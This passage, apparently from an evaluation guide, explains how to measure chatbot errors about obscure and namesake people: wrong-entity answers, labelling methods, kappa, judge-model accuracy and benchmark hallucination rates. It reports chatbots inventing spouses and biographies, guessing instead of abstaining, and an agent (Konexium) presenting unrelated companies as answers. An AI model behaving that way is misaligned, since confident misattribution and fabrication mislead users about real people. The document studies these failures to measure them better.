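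All ten models did worst on questions that left out necessary information, handling only 1% to 12% of them correctly with search. Xie and colleagues attribute this to "accidental disambiguation", in which the search results supply a subject the user never specified. That is plausible, but their example is weak evidence for it. The question was about the criteria "we" had to meet to adopt the euro, and the model treated "we" as Britain even without search. There were also only 86 questions with missing information, and few real users ask anything so convoluted.

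Another of their examples is closer to a mix-up between namesakes. The question was about the release date of a scientist's first number-one pop hit, and the clues pointed to Isaac Newton. GPT-5.4 found enough evidence to show that the question made no sense, but still answered with the release date of "Magic" by Olivia Newton-John.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) found a similar problem in a test on American company filings. In 180 attempts, systems gave six confident false answers, all from a method that queried a database by name. Each of the six treated different people with the same surname as one person. The researchers had chosen surnames shared by at least two people, so the test shows how the error arises but not how common it is. Their remedy was to link each person to a fixed identifier before reading any text about them.

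A name alone isn't enough to tell apart two people who share it. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) gave five models five pairs of records, each pair describing two historical people with identical names. Given only the names, every model got all five pairs wrong. Given evidence such as dates and family ties, one of the models told the people apart in four pairs and declined to decide on the fifth.

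### Asking chatbots who is married to whom

Journalists have found errors by asking chatbots about people's spouses. Al-Sibai, who was unmarried, reports in *If You Ask AI Who You’re Married To* that Gemini named as her husband Ahmad Durak Sibai, a Syrian painter born in 1935 who appears to have died in the 1980s. A chatbot also said that her colleague Frank Landymore was married to an Austrian composer with the same surname.

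ChatGPT repeatedly said that the writer Rax King was married to "Levon Honkers", a joke that King had put in her display name on X. Other answers were about Ben Fritz of The Wall Street Journal, whose column prompted the experiment. Models variously said that he was married to a tennis influencer, a woman from Iowa and a writer he had never met. Claude generally declined to answer.

When asked about the Futurism contributor Joe Wilkins, ChatGPT probably described an American poet of the same name. It declined to name a spouse, but said he was a professor with two children who had published a memoir and several poetry collections. The poet teaches at a university and has also published a memoir and several collections. Al-Sibai calls ChatGPT's description a fake biography, and a labeller who didn't search for namesakes would count it as a fabrication.

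These anecdotes can't give us an error rate, because Al-Sibai tried different wordings, asked about friends and colleagues, and reported the replies that stood out. "Who is she married to?" also implies that there is a spouse, so it is more likely than "Is she married?" to produce an invented one. The article doesn't say whether the chatbots searched the web. The cases still help us choose what to look for, especially relatives a chatbot apparently found by matching surnames.

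### Companies nobody asked about

The clearest measurement of answers about the wrong entity from systems with search concerns African companies. *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) tested three systems in November 2026 on 150 questions about businesses in six countries. Of these, 66 were about a named company, such as whether it was operating and where its head office was. The researchers had made up 24 of the companies, and the other 42 were real.

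All three systems used the same language model, so the differences came from how they found and checked evidence. One searched a fixed collection of pages, and another read the top five results of a web search. The third, an agent called Konexium, planned its own searches, visited many sites and checked what it found.

| | Fixed collection | Simple web search | Konexium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by the cited page, average per question | 98% | 98% | 68% |
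| Available facts about named companies that it supplied | 63% | 78% | 0% |
| Made-up companies for which it reported real firms | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The first row counts a claim about the wrong company as an error. Konexium never gave a correct answer about a named company. For 45 of the 66 it did no research, and for 20 of the other 21 it reported different companies. When asked about the made-up Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd, it returned 17 other firms.

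Most of the substitute firms offered consulting, outsourcing or company registration. Konexium apparently interpreted "Is this company registered and operating in Nigeria?" as a request for firms that handle registration. It checked each firm it found, but never checked whether that firm was the one in the question.

Konexium gave wrong answers about 5 of the 24 made-up companies, but those were the only five it researched. It returned nothing for the other 19 because it had not started on them, which looks like caution in the results. A tester should record whether a system searched at all, and report empty answers separately when it didn't.

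The simple systems also confused names occasionally. One supported a claim about "Dana Pharmaceuticals" with a list that included only Dana Drugs Limited. They scored high partly because their instructions told them to give a source for every value and leave out anything the sources didn't state. Konexium is one product, which the paper's first author founded, so its failure doesn't show that elaborate agents are generally worse. But the contrast shows that more searching and checking won't help if the system has lost track of who the question is about.

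### Labelling an answer that cites its sources

The African study also shows that labellers can easily miss this error. Two people labelled 102 claims and disagreed with the judge model on 26. In 18 of those, they had marked a claim about the wrong company as supported because the cited page did describe that company. Under their written guide, they should have labelled such claims "wrong entity". The labellers marked 97% of Konexium's claims in this sample as supported, but only 50% were supported under the guide's rule.

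Gibba and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether an answer concerns the right entity alongside whether its source supports it. The safest way is to make these separate questions and to ask about the entity first:

1. Save a copy of every page the reply cites, since pages change.
2. For each page, write down whom or what it is about. Match it to the intended person by at least one fact besides the name, such as an employer, a place or a date.
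3. If the page is about someone else, label the claim "wrong entity", even if the page supports it word for word. If the page doesn't give enough detail to tell, label it "entity unclear".
4. If the page is about the right person, decide whether it supports the claim.
5. Compare any unsupported claim with the facts collected beforehand. A claim can be true even if its citation is bad.
6. Read the whole reply again and check whether it combines facts about different people.

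Here is how this would work for a reply about Quarmby the engineer:

| Claim | Cited page | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She is a retired bridge engineer | Her newspaper interview, which says so | Supported |
| She worked in Kent | The same interview, which places her in northern England | Unsupported, and false |
| She plays the cello in Bristol | The orchestra's website, about the other Quarmby | Wrong entity |
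| She won a local prize in 2011 | A list of winners that gives only names | Entity unclear |
| She wrote two technical reports | A page that no longer opens | Unreachable; true according to the collected facts |

A labeller who only compared claims with pages would pass the engineering career, the cello and the prize, which are three of the four claims whose pages open. Only the engineering career is known to be about the right woman. The reply is also marked "merged" because it gives the engineer the cellist's career.

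## Labelling answers by keyword, by hand and by model

A test of the size proposed earlier produces 7,000 replies per model. Labelling them by hand at one minute each would take about 117 hours per model, and looking for a namesake takes longer than a minute. Most testers will therefore need a faster method for most of the replies, and a hand-labelled sample to check its accuracy.

### Keyword lists

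The cheapest method is a program that searches each reply for phrases such as "I can't" or "I don't have any information". It always gives the same reply the same label.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, checked such a keyword list by hand. Three small models had written 360 explanations of how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to someone of a given nationality and mental health history. Their program flagged any explanation that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or had fewer than 50 characters. It flagged 67, and one researcher read them all and judged 63 to be refusals. The program's precision, the share of flagged explanations that are refusals, was therefore 94% (95% confidence interval 85% to 98%).

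In all four false positives, the phrase came in the middle of a substantive answer. A biography that quotes Ilse Quarmby as saying "I cannot imagine a better job" would cause the same error. All 54 replies that began with the phrase were refusals, compared with 9 of the 13 in which it came later, so it helps to record where in the reply the phrase occurs.

Precision says nothing about missed refusals, because the calculation uses only the replies that the program flagged. The measure for those is recall:

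precision = refusals flagged / all replies flagged

recall = refusals flagged / all refusals

A keyword list with one very specific phrase could have perfect precision and miss nearly every refusal. Kashif and colleagues also searched the unflagged replies for other ways of refusing and found none, which is reassuring, but a search finds only the wordings someone thinks of. They acknowledge that they didn't estimate recall from a random sample.

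In a second set of 360 replies, Llama 3.1 often wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the original search pattern matched only a straight one. Without a fix, the program would have found 71 refusals instead of 91. The 20 it would have missed were all replies to prompts about North Koreans. The model refused those prompts 1.76 times as often as prompts about Americans, but the original pattern would have given a ratio of 1.15.

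To estimate recall, a tester has to read some of the replies that the program did not flag. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 5,000 replies and 940 of those are refusals. The tester reads 200 of the other 4,000, chosen at random, and finds four more refusals. That suggests the program missed about 80 refusals and has a recall of about 92%, though with only four cases the true recall could be between about 82% and 97%.

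Adding phrases to the keyword list raises recall but usually lowers precision. Of the 297 explanations in the first set that weren't refusals, 36 opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered. Adding "As an AI" could have cut precision to about 61%.

Keywords work less well for questions about obscure names, because a chatbot can admit ignorance in many ways. Brzezinka gave up on a six-phrase list that missed both real refusals and matched only a song title. A low number of false positives isn't enough reason to keep a list either. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) describes a review that found only four false positives in 4,500 records, but the researchers still switched to a model-assisted method for their main results.

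A keyword list is best for fixed messages, such as the error ChatGPT gave for David Mayer, and for finding answers that may need a rare label. A search for "fictional", "character", "novel" or "does not exist" should find most answers that wrongly call a real person fictional. It should also pick up many biographies of novelists, and a person can then sort the results.

### Double coding and Cohen's kappa

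Measuring how often a program mislabels replies requires a set of correct labels to compare against. The standard method is double coding, in which two people label the same replies independently. Li and colleagues, who classified the reasons models give for refusing, first tested their codebook in three rounds of 20 to 25 replies, discussing their disagreements and revising the rules after each round. Two of them then labelled 100 replies separately. They calculated their agreement before discussing the disputed cases, since doing so afterwards would have made the codebook look clearer than it was. They then settled those cases, a step called adjudication, and used the final labels to check their judge model.

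Raw agreement can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned "yes" at random, as often as it did in the actual labelling. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the usual scale, which *Whose Safety?* (2026) also uses, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and above 0.80 is almost perfect.

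Suppose two labellers, A and B, go through 200 replies and mark two labels:

| Label | Both yes | Only A | Only B | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 85 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 95% | 0.90 |
| False fiction claim | 3 | 5 | 5 | 187 | 95% | 0.35 |

Each labeller marks 45% of the replies as refusals, so chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.55², or 50.5%, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.505) / 0.495 = 0.90. Each marks only 4% as false fiction claims, so chance agreement is 92.3%. That leaves little room for agreement above chance, and the same ten disagreements reduce kappa to 0.35.

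The low kappa partly reflects real disagreement, since the labellers agreed on only 3 of the 13 replies that either of them marked as a fiction claim. But kappa is also very unstable when a label is rare. If B had marked one more of the replies that A marked as a fiction claim, kappa would have risen from 0.35 to 0.45. The same change for refusals would have raised it from 0.90 to 0.91.

Kappa is useless when one rater gives every item the same score, because it is then 0 even if the other rater agrees on almost every item. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) found this, and in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items and had a kappa of 0.00. The geospatial study also reports 0.00 for a question on which the raters agreed about all 14 items. If both raters gave every item the same score, the formula is zero divided by zero, which is why Li and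 colleagues left kappa undefined for hedging. When Li's team compared their judge model with the final labels, five features each had 96.1% agreement, but their kappas ranged from 0.55 to 0.92.

Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when a label is rare. In the example above, AC1 is 0.90 for refusals and 0.95 for false fiction claims, so the label that the labellers found much harder appears more reliable. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a related objection from the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who stress that AC1 uses a different model of chance and is not a corrected version of kappa.

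For a rare label, it is better to publish the four counts and the positive agreement:

positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + only A + only B)

This gives 94% for refusals and 38% for false fiction claims, which describes the problem much better than 95% for both. Thirteen replies are also too few to test a rule. Two labellers could each label the same 100 additional candidates from a keyword search to see whether they disagree about something specific, such as replies that mention fiction as one of two possibilities.

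High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two people can make the same mistake, such as overlooking that a cited page is about the wrong company.

### One man checks his own biography

Monperrus (2026) had an unusual advantage in labelling the replies for *MonperrusBench* because they were about him. He is a software engineering researcher who isn't widely known and knows of no namesake. Between April 2025 and February 2026, he sent models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" through their APIs, with randomness turned off where possible, and counted the false statements in each reply.

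Few other people could have done this checking. For example, Grok 4 listed photography among his interests, a claim almost anyone else would have had to mark "unverified". Many errors were close to the truth. Several models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, and one credited him with a tool that his former students had built without him.

The report gives the number of models as 29 in its text but lists 33 in its full table. GPT-4 has eight errors in the text and seven in the table. Thirteen models made no errors, and the others made from one to ten or more. Each model gave only one reply, so small differences between models mean little. For example, GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none, which could easily be chance.

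Monperrus takes the 13 results with no errors as proof that models can write accurately about him. Some of them probably can, but a non-answer would also have zero errors. GPT-5 nano, one of the 13, gave the shortest reply, about an eighth of the length of the longest. Monperrus also lists six of the 13 among the models that wrote in the first person, with phrases such as "I don't have". Being on that list doesn't prove that a model refused, because Grok 4 is on it too and made nine errors. Another model, from the Qwen family, replied that no widely recognised person had the name and gave no biography. Monperrus calls this "a different kind of failure", and the model isn't in the table. Counting true statements as well as false ones would have shown which of the 13 replies were accurate biographies.

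He then tested whether judge models could do the counting. Each judge received a biography and a list of all the false statements he had found in any reply, and had to say which of them the biography contained. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
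| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The range shows how much the choice of judge matters, but the task was much easier than fact-checking because the judges only had to match text against known errors. Monperrus notes that they can't detect an error missing from the list. If a model invented a new employer for him, none of these judges would count it.

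Gemini 3 Pro made four errors in its own biography of Monperrus and was still the best judge, so a judge evidently doesn't need to know about the person already if it is given the right information. In a test of obscure names, that information would be the facts that the tester collected about each person. Claude Opus 4.5 found slightly more of the errors than Gemini 3 Pro, but 28% of its matches were wrong, compared with about 1% of Gemini's. F1 alone doesn't show this difference, which matters in practice. Opus would be better for picking out passages for a person to read, and Gemini for counting without supervision.

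### Checking a judge against hand labels

Judge models are usually better at broad labels than at fine ones. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of models that invent programming tools, the judge's labels for the overall outcome matched 94% of 138 hand-checked labels, and it found every refusal. Among the 42 replies that both the judge and the researchers labelled as hallucinations, their labels for the specific behaviour matched only 67% of the time. The 94% may be slightly too high, because the researchers first labelled the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts but then re-examined only the disagreements, so any mistakes they shared with the judge went uncorrected.

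Labels that are easy for people can still be hard for a judge. For all 77 refusals, Li and colleagues' two labellers agreed on whether the model had recommended a morally better alternative, but the judge matched the final label on only 62. A tester therefore has to check the judge on every label, even if the codebook is clear.

Hedged answers are likely to be miscounted. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people labelled 100 replies and were unanimous on 93. By majority vote, they counted 33 abstentions. An automatic detector, which used a judge model for most replies and keywords for the rest, counted 43. It found 30 of the 33 but also included 13 replies that gave an answer. Most of these 13 either expressed doubt before giving a definite answer or correctly answered "No" or "Neither". A detector like this would probably count "I'm not certain,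 but I believe she was an engineer" as a refusal.

The most useful figures for a judge are its sensitivity, which is the same as recall, and its specificity, the share of replies without the label that it correctly leaves unmarked. Overall accuracy is misleading for rare labels. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 replies, of which 8.3% violated a policy:

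| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Judge B is more accurate overall, but a judge that never reported a violation would be more accurate than either, at 91.7%. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because it preserves more of the difference between two models. If one model violates the policy ten percentage points more often than another, the measured gap will be about 6.1 points with Judge A and 4.9 with Judge B. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is known as Youden's J.

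A random sample contains too few examples of a rare label to measure sensitivity well. If about 6% of replies are false fiction claims, 300 random replies will contain about 17. A judge that finds 15 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 66% to 97%. The tester should add more fiction claims to the hand-labelled sample, taken from a keyword search, other models' replies or an earlier test.

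The extra cases should not be chosen only by the judge's verdicts, because this distorts its measured accuracy. Suppose a judge marks 80 of 1,000 replies as false fiction claims, of which 52 really are, and misses about six among the other 920. Its sensitivity is about 0.90 and its specificity 0.97. A tester who hand-labels the 80 marked replies and 80 of the others will probably find at most one missed claim. The judge's sensitivity will then appear to be 98% or more and its specificity only about 74%, because the sample contains all of its false alarms but few of its correct "no" verdicts. Giving each unmarked reply in the sample a weight of 11.5, since 80 of them represent 920, removes this distortion. Choosing cases by keyword search causes a milder distortion, because the search is more likely to find plainly worded claims, which are also easier for the judge to identify.

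### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

With these two figures, a tester can correct the rate that the judge reports. The judge marks a share q₁ of the real cases, its sensitivity, and wrongly marks a share 1 − q₀ of everything else, where q₀ is its specificity. If θ is the true rate, the observed rate p is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

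θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With an observed rate of 8%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.87, or about 5.7%. False alarms outnumber missed cases because they can occur in many more replies. This judge will overstate true rates below about 23% and understate those above it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the formula still works when the hand-labelled sample has a different mix of labels from the test, as an enriched sample does, provided the judge's accuracy on each label is the same in both. They also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the 8% comes from 1,000 replies and the error rates from 100 fiction claims and 200 other replies, the interval around 5.7% runs from about 2% to 9%.

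Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is estimated from six false alarms among 200 replies. By Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the hand labels, this tester should label about six ordinary replies for every fiction claim, so enrichment should stop well short of an even split.

The correction can produce a negative rate when the reported rate is very low. If the same judge reported 2%, the formula would give about −1%, because false alarms alone should have produced 3%. The tester can then report only that the true rate is near zero, with an upper limit. Judges can also miss faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault in a company's AI agents, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate.

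When a tester has one batch of replies to measure, there is a better use for the same hand labels. These are approximate margins of error for three ways of spending 300 labels in the example above, if every reply is independent:

| What the tester labels by hand | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 300 random replies, with no judge | ±2.6 points |
| 100 fiction claims and 200 other replies from earlier tests, to correct the judge's rate | ±3.4 points |
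| All 80 replies that the judge marked, and 220 random ones from the other 920 | ±1.7 points |

Correcting the judge's rate is the least precise of these methods. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, and similarly found that none would have given a more precise result than using the human labels directly, though a judge did on an easier set.

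Reading every answer the judge marked works best because it removes all the false alarms. If the tester confirms 52 of the 80 marked answers and finds one missed claim among the 220 sampled from the other 920, the estimate is (52 + 920 × 1/220) / 1,000, or about 5.6%. The formula is worth using when the tester wants to run the same judge on many later batches without labelling each batch.

Reusing error rates is risky if the judge labels some chatbots' answers less accurately than others'. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference. Mistral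 Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

False fiction claims could produce the same kind of reversal. One chatbot may state flatly that Quarmby is a character in a novel, while another mentions the possibility at the end of a long apology, where a judge will probably miss it more often. The hand-labelled sample should therefore include replies from every chatbot in the comparison, and the tester should publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each chatbot.

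## Turning labels into rates that can be compared

After labeling the responses, the tester counts each type and must choose what to divide each count by. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave a rate of 51%. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, asks different questions from OpenAI and divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which is much smaller than the total number of questions.

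### The measures and their denominators

In the formulas below, c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and a the number of non-answers. N is their total. SimpleQA has no grade for partially correct answers, so p is zero there.

| Measure | Formula | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a response type | replies of that type / all replies | All replies about one group of names |
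| Abstention rate | non-answers / questions | Only questions that call for a non-answer, such as those about invented names |
| Over-abstention rate | non-answers / questions | Only answerable questions |
| Accuracy | c / N | All questions |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | c / (c + i) | Questions the model tried to answer |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2c / (N + c + i) | All questions plus attempted ones |
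| AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | Questions the model did not get fully right |
| AA-Omniscience's index | 100 × (c − i) / N | All questions |

Itai and colleagues define the abstention and over-abstention rates in this way, so that each has its own set of questions.

It is hard to say whether a question about an obscure person is answerable. "Who is Ilse Quarmby?" has a right answer, but a chatbot that has never read about her should decline to give one. The over-abstention rate therefore measures needless caution only for well-known names, because for obscure names it also includes refusals that come from ignorance. A tester could exclude those refusals by counting only the people whom the same chatbot described correctly when told to answer.

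SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, which simplifies to the formula in the table. It still encourages guessing. Replacing a non-answer with a guess adds one to the denominator and, on average, twice the guess's chance of being right to the numerator, so the guess raises the score whenever that chance is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 35% gains from any guess that is more than 17.5% likely to be right.

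Under AA-Omniscience's index, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point, in which case a guess would need only a better than one-in-three chance of being right.

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the chance that an answer is false. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, the rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting. Haiku got 16% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 39%. These figures imply that Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. A definite answer from either model was therefore right a little over 40% of the time, and Haiku gave far fewer false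 answers because it answered far fewer questions.

### A cautious chatbot and one that always answers

Suppose two chatbots each answer one question about 200 well-known people, 200 obscure ones and 200 invented ones. These results are made up:

| | Cautious chatbot | Chatbot that always answers |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known: right / wrong / non-answer | 140 / 4 / 56 | 190 / 10 / 0 |
| Obscure: right / wrong / non-answer | 10 / 6 / 184 | 40 / 160 / 0 |
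| Invented: wrong / non-answer | 10 / 190 | 200 / 0 |

The abstention rate below uses the invented names, and the other measures use the 400 real ones:

| Measure | Cautious | Always answers | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of replies about obscure names | 3% | 80% | Cautious |
| Abstention rate | 95% | 0% | Cautious |
| Over-abstention rate | 60% | 0% | Always answers |
| Accuracy | 37.5% | 57.5% | Always answers |
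| Accuracy among attempted answers | 93.8% | 57.5% | Cautious |
| F-score | 53.6% | 57.5% | Always answers |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | 100% | Cautious |
| Index | 35 | 15 | Cautious |

A company could truthfully advertise either chatbot as the better one. The mix of names can also reverse the result. The chatbot that always answers scores 90 on the index to the other's 68 for well-known names, but −60 to the other's 2 for obscure names.

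The same reversal occurs with real models. Haas and colleagues tested 13 of them on SimpleQA Verified in 2025. GPT-4o attempted 97.0% of the questions and got 34.4% right. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and got 19.2% right. Of the questions each model attempted, Opus 4 got 54.1% right and GPT-4o got 35.5% right, but GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 34.9% to 28.3%. On AA-Omniscience's index, the same results would give Opus 4 a score of about 3 and GPT-4o about −28, and Opus 4 would rise from seventh place to fourth.

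Their results table also has a column called "Hedged", which is 64.5% for Opus 4. In every row, this figure is 100% minus the percentage of attempted answers, so it is the rate of non-answers. A reply such as "I think she was an engineer" would count as attempted. Anyone who used that column to compare rates of hedged answers would therefore be comparing rates of refusal.

### How current models score

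In October 2026, AA-Omniscience moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones. It also replaced the judge model and now calls the index the "net score". Most models score lower on the new version because it is harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

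Gemini 4 Carbon leads the autumn 2026 standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Newer models have come out since.

The formulas make it possible to work out roughly what the first- and third-placed models did:

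| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. If we ignore partly right answers, the two models' SimpleQA F-scores would be almost equal, at about 72%. Gemini 4 Argon has a very low hallucination rate, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because otherwise its net score would be among the top three.

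A low hallucination rate can be almost worthless on its own. In the September 2026 standings for the first version of Jackson and colleagues' test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but this very small model ranked far from the top for accuracy and on the index. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. It would also score zero on the index, which would have placed it fourth of 37 at the launch in 2025, because only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero.

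The best index on the first version rose from 4.8 at launch to 44 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher. But new models aren't always more cautious than their predecessors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 answers more often when it is unsure, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%.

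Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified as 72.1%, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those figures are a year old, and the best models of late 2026 have probably passed them. Epoch AI also runs the test, but since August 2026 it has told models to guess, so its newer results can't show how often a model would otherwise decline to answer.

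### What factual questions leave out

Some of these questions are about fairly obscure people. One in SimpleQA Verified asks where David Hibbett took his bachelor's degree, and another asks how many games Matija Radović played for a college basketball team in one season. A model that declines to answer when it lacks such a fact may well decline to describe Quarmby too, so a chatbot's hallucination rate is a sensible first guide to how it will treat unfamiliar names.

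It is only a guess, for several reasons. Each of these questions, like NameRank's, implies that the person exists and usually adds a detail, which makes the model less likely to call the person fictional or ask a clarifying question. Each also has one short answer, unlike "Who is she?" AA-Omniscience draws its questions from published sources on 42 professional and academic subjects, all in English, and few private individuals would appear there.

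The prompt matters too. AA-Omniscience tells models that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer, but users rarely tell them this.

Neither test includes invented names, so neither gives an abstention rate for people who don't exist. They also have no separate grades for wrong-entity answers, name-based guesses or false denials.

A tester could find out fairly cheaply how well these scores predict answers about obscure people by asking 20 models about the same 200 people and comparing the ranking by fabrication rate with the ranking by AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. A strong correlation would make the published scores useful for choosing a chatbot. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

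### What happens when refusals are dropped

When testers remove refusals before calculating anything, the remaining replies are no longer a fair sample of what users receive. Testers sometimes do this because a refusal contains no claims to check.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about 100 obscure people with English names and 100 equally obscure people with Yoruba names:

| | English names | Yoruba names |
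|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20 | 70 |
| Fabrications | 40 | 24 |
| Other answers | 40 | 6 |
| Fabrication rate, all replies | 40% | 24% |
| Fabrication rate, refusals dropped | 50% | 80% |

The chatbot invents less about people with Yoruba names than about the other group when refusals are included, but appears to invent much more when they are dropped. Both rates are correct. The first is the chance that a user who asks about such a person will read an invention, and the second is the chance that a biography is invented once the chatbot has given one. Neither rate shows the most obvious difference between the groups, which is that the chatbot refuses 70% of the time for people with Yoruba names and 20% of the time for the other group.

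Comparisons between chatbots can reverse in the same way. One chatbot might decline to describe 160 of 200 obscure people and invent biographies for 30 of the other 40. Another might decline 20 and invent biographies for 108 of the other 180. With refusals excluded, the first chatbot's fabrication rate is 75% and the second's is 60%. Over all 200 people, the rates are 15% and 54%.

Kashif and colleagues measured this effect in replies about North Koreans and Americans. In the first set, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Dropping the refusals before scoring removed that disparity from the data. Including them didn't help, because the better judge models mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. One judge had flagged replies about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans, and this ratio fell to 2.03 when refusals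 were included, which made the group that the model refused more often seem better treated than before.

The refusals all came from one small model, and sanctions on North Korea could explain some of them, so the study doesn't show how common such gaps are. Its recommendation to report each group's refusal rate next to the results for the answers still seems right. Kashif and colleagues also advise using a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

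Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 passed 9% of AA-Omniscience questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so the published score measures the two models combined. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Publishing both is better, since a reader may want to know about the model alone or about the product, which uses both models.

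Artificial Analysis also retries a failed request up to 30 times. This makes sense for network faults, but in a test of names it could hide a filter that blocks requests only some of the time.

Removing names because a particular chatbot recognised them can also put that chatbot at a disadvantage in comparisons. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, close relatives of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost about four points each. The selection probably contributed to these drops, although later Gemini models lost little or nothing.

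### How much a rate could be off by chance

If a chatbot calls 12 of 200 obscure real people fictional, the rate is 6%. For a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson formula works well even when the count is small:

interval = [r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of names and z is 1.96. The interval for 12 in 200 runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one person in 29 to one in 10.

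The true rate can be above zero even when a test finds no cases. If the rate were θ, the chance of seeing no cases among 200 names would be (1 − θ)²⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when θ is about 1.5%, so by the usual convention 1.5% is the upper limit. Dividing three by the number of names gives roughly the same limit. To show that a chatbot calls fewer than 0.3% of obscure people fictional, a tester would need about 1,000 names without a case.

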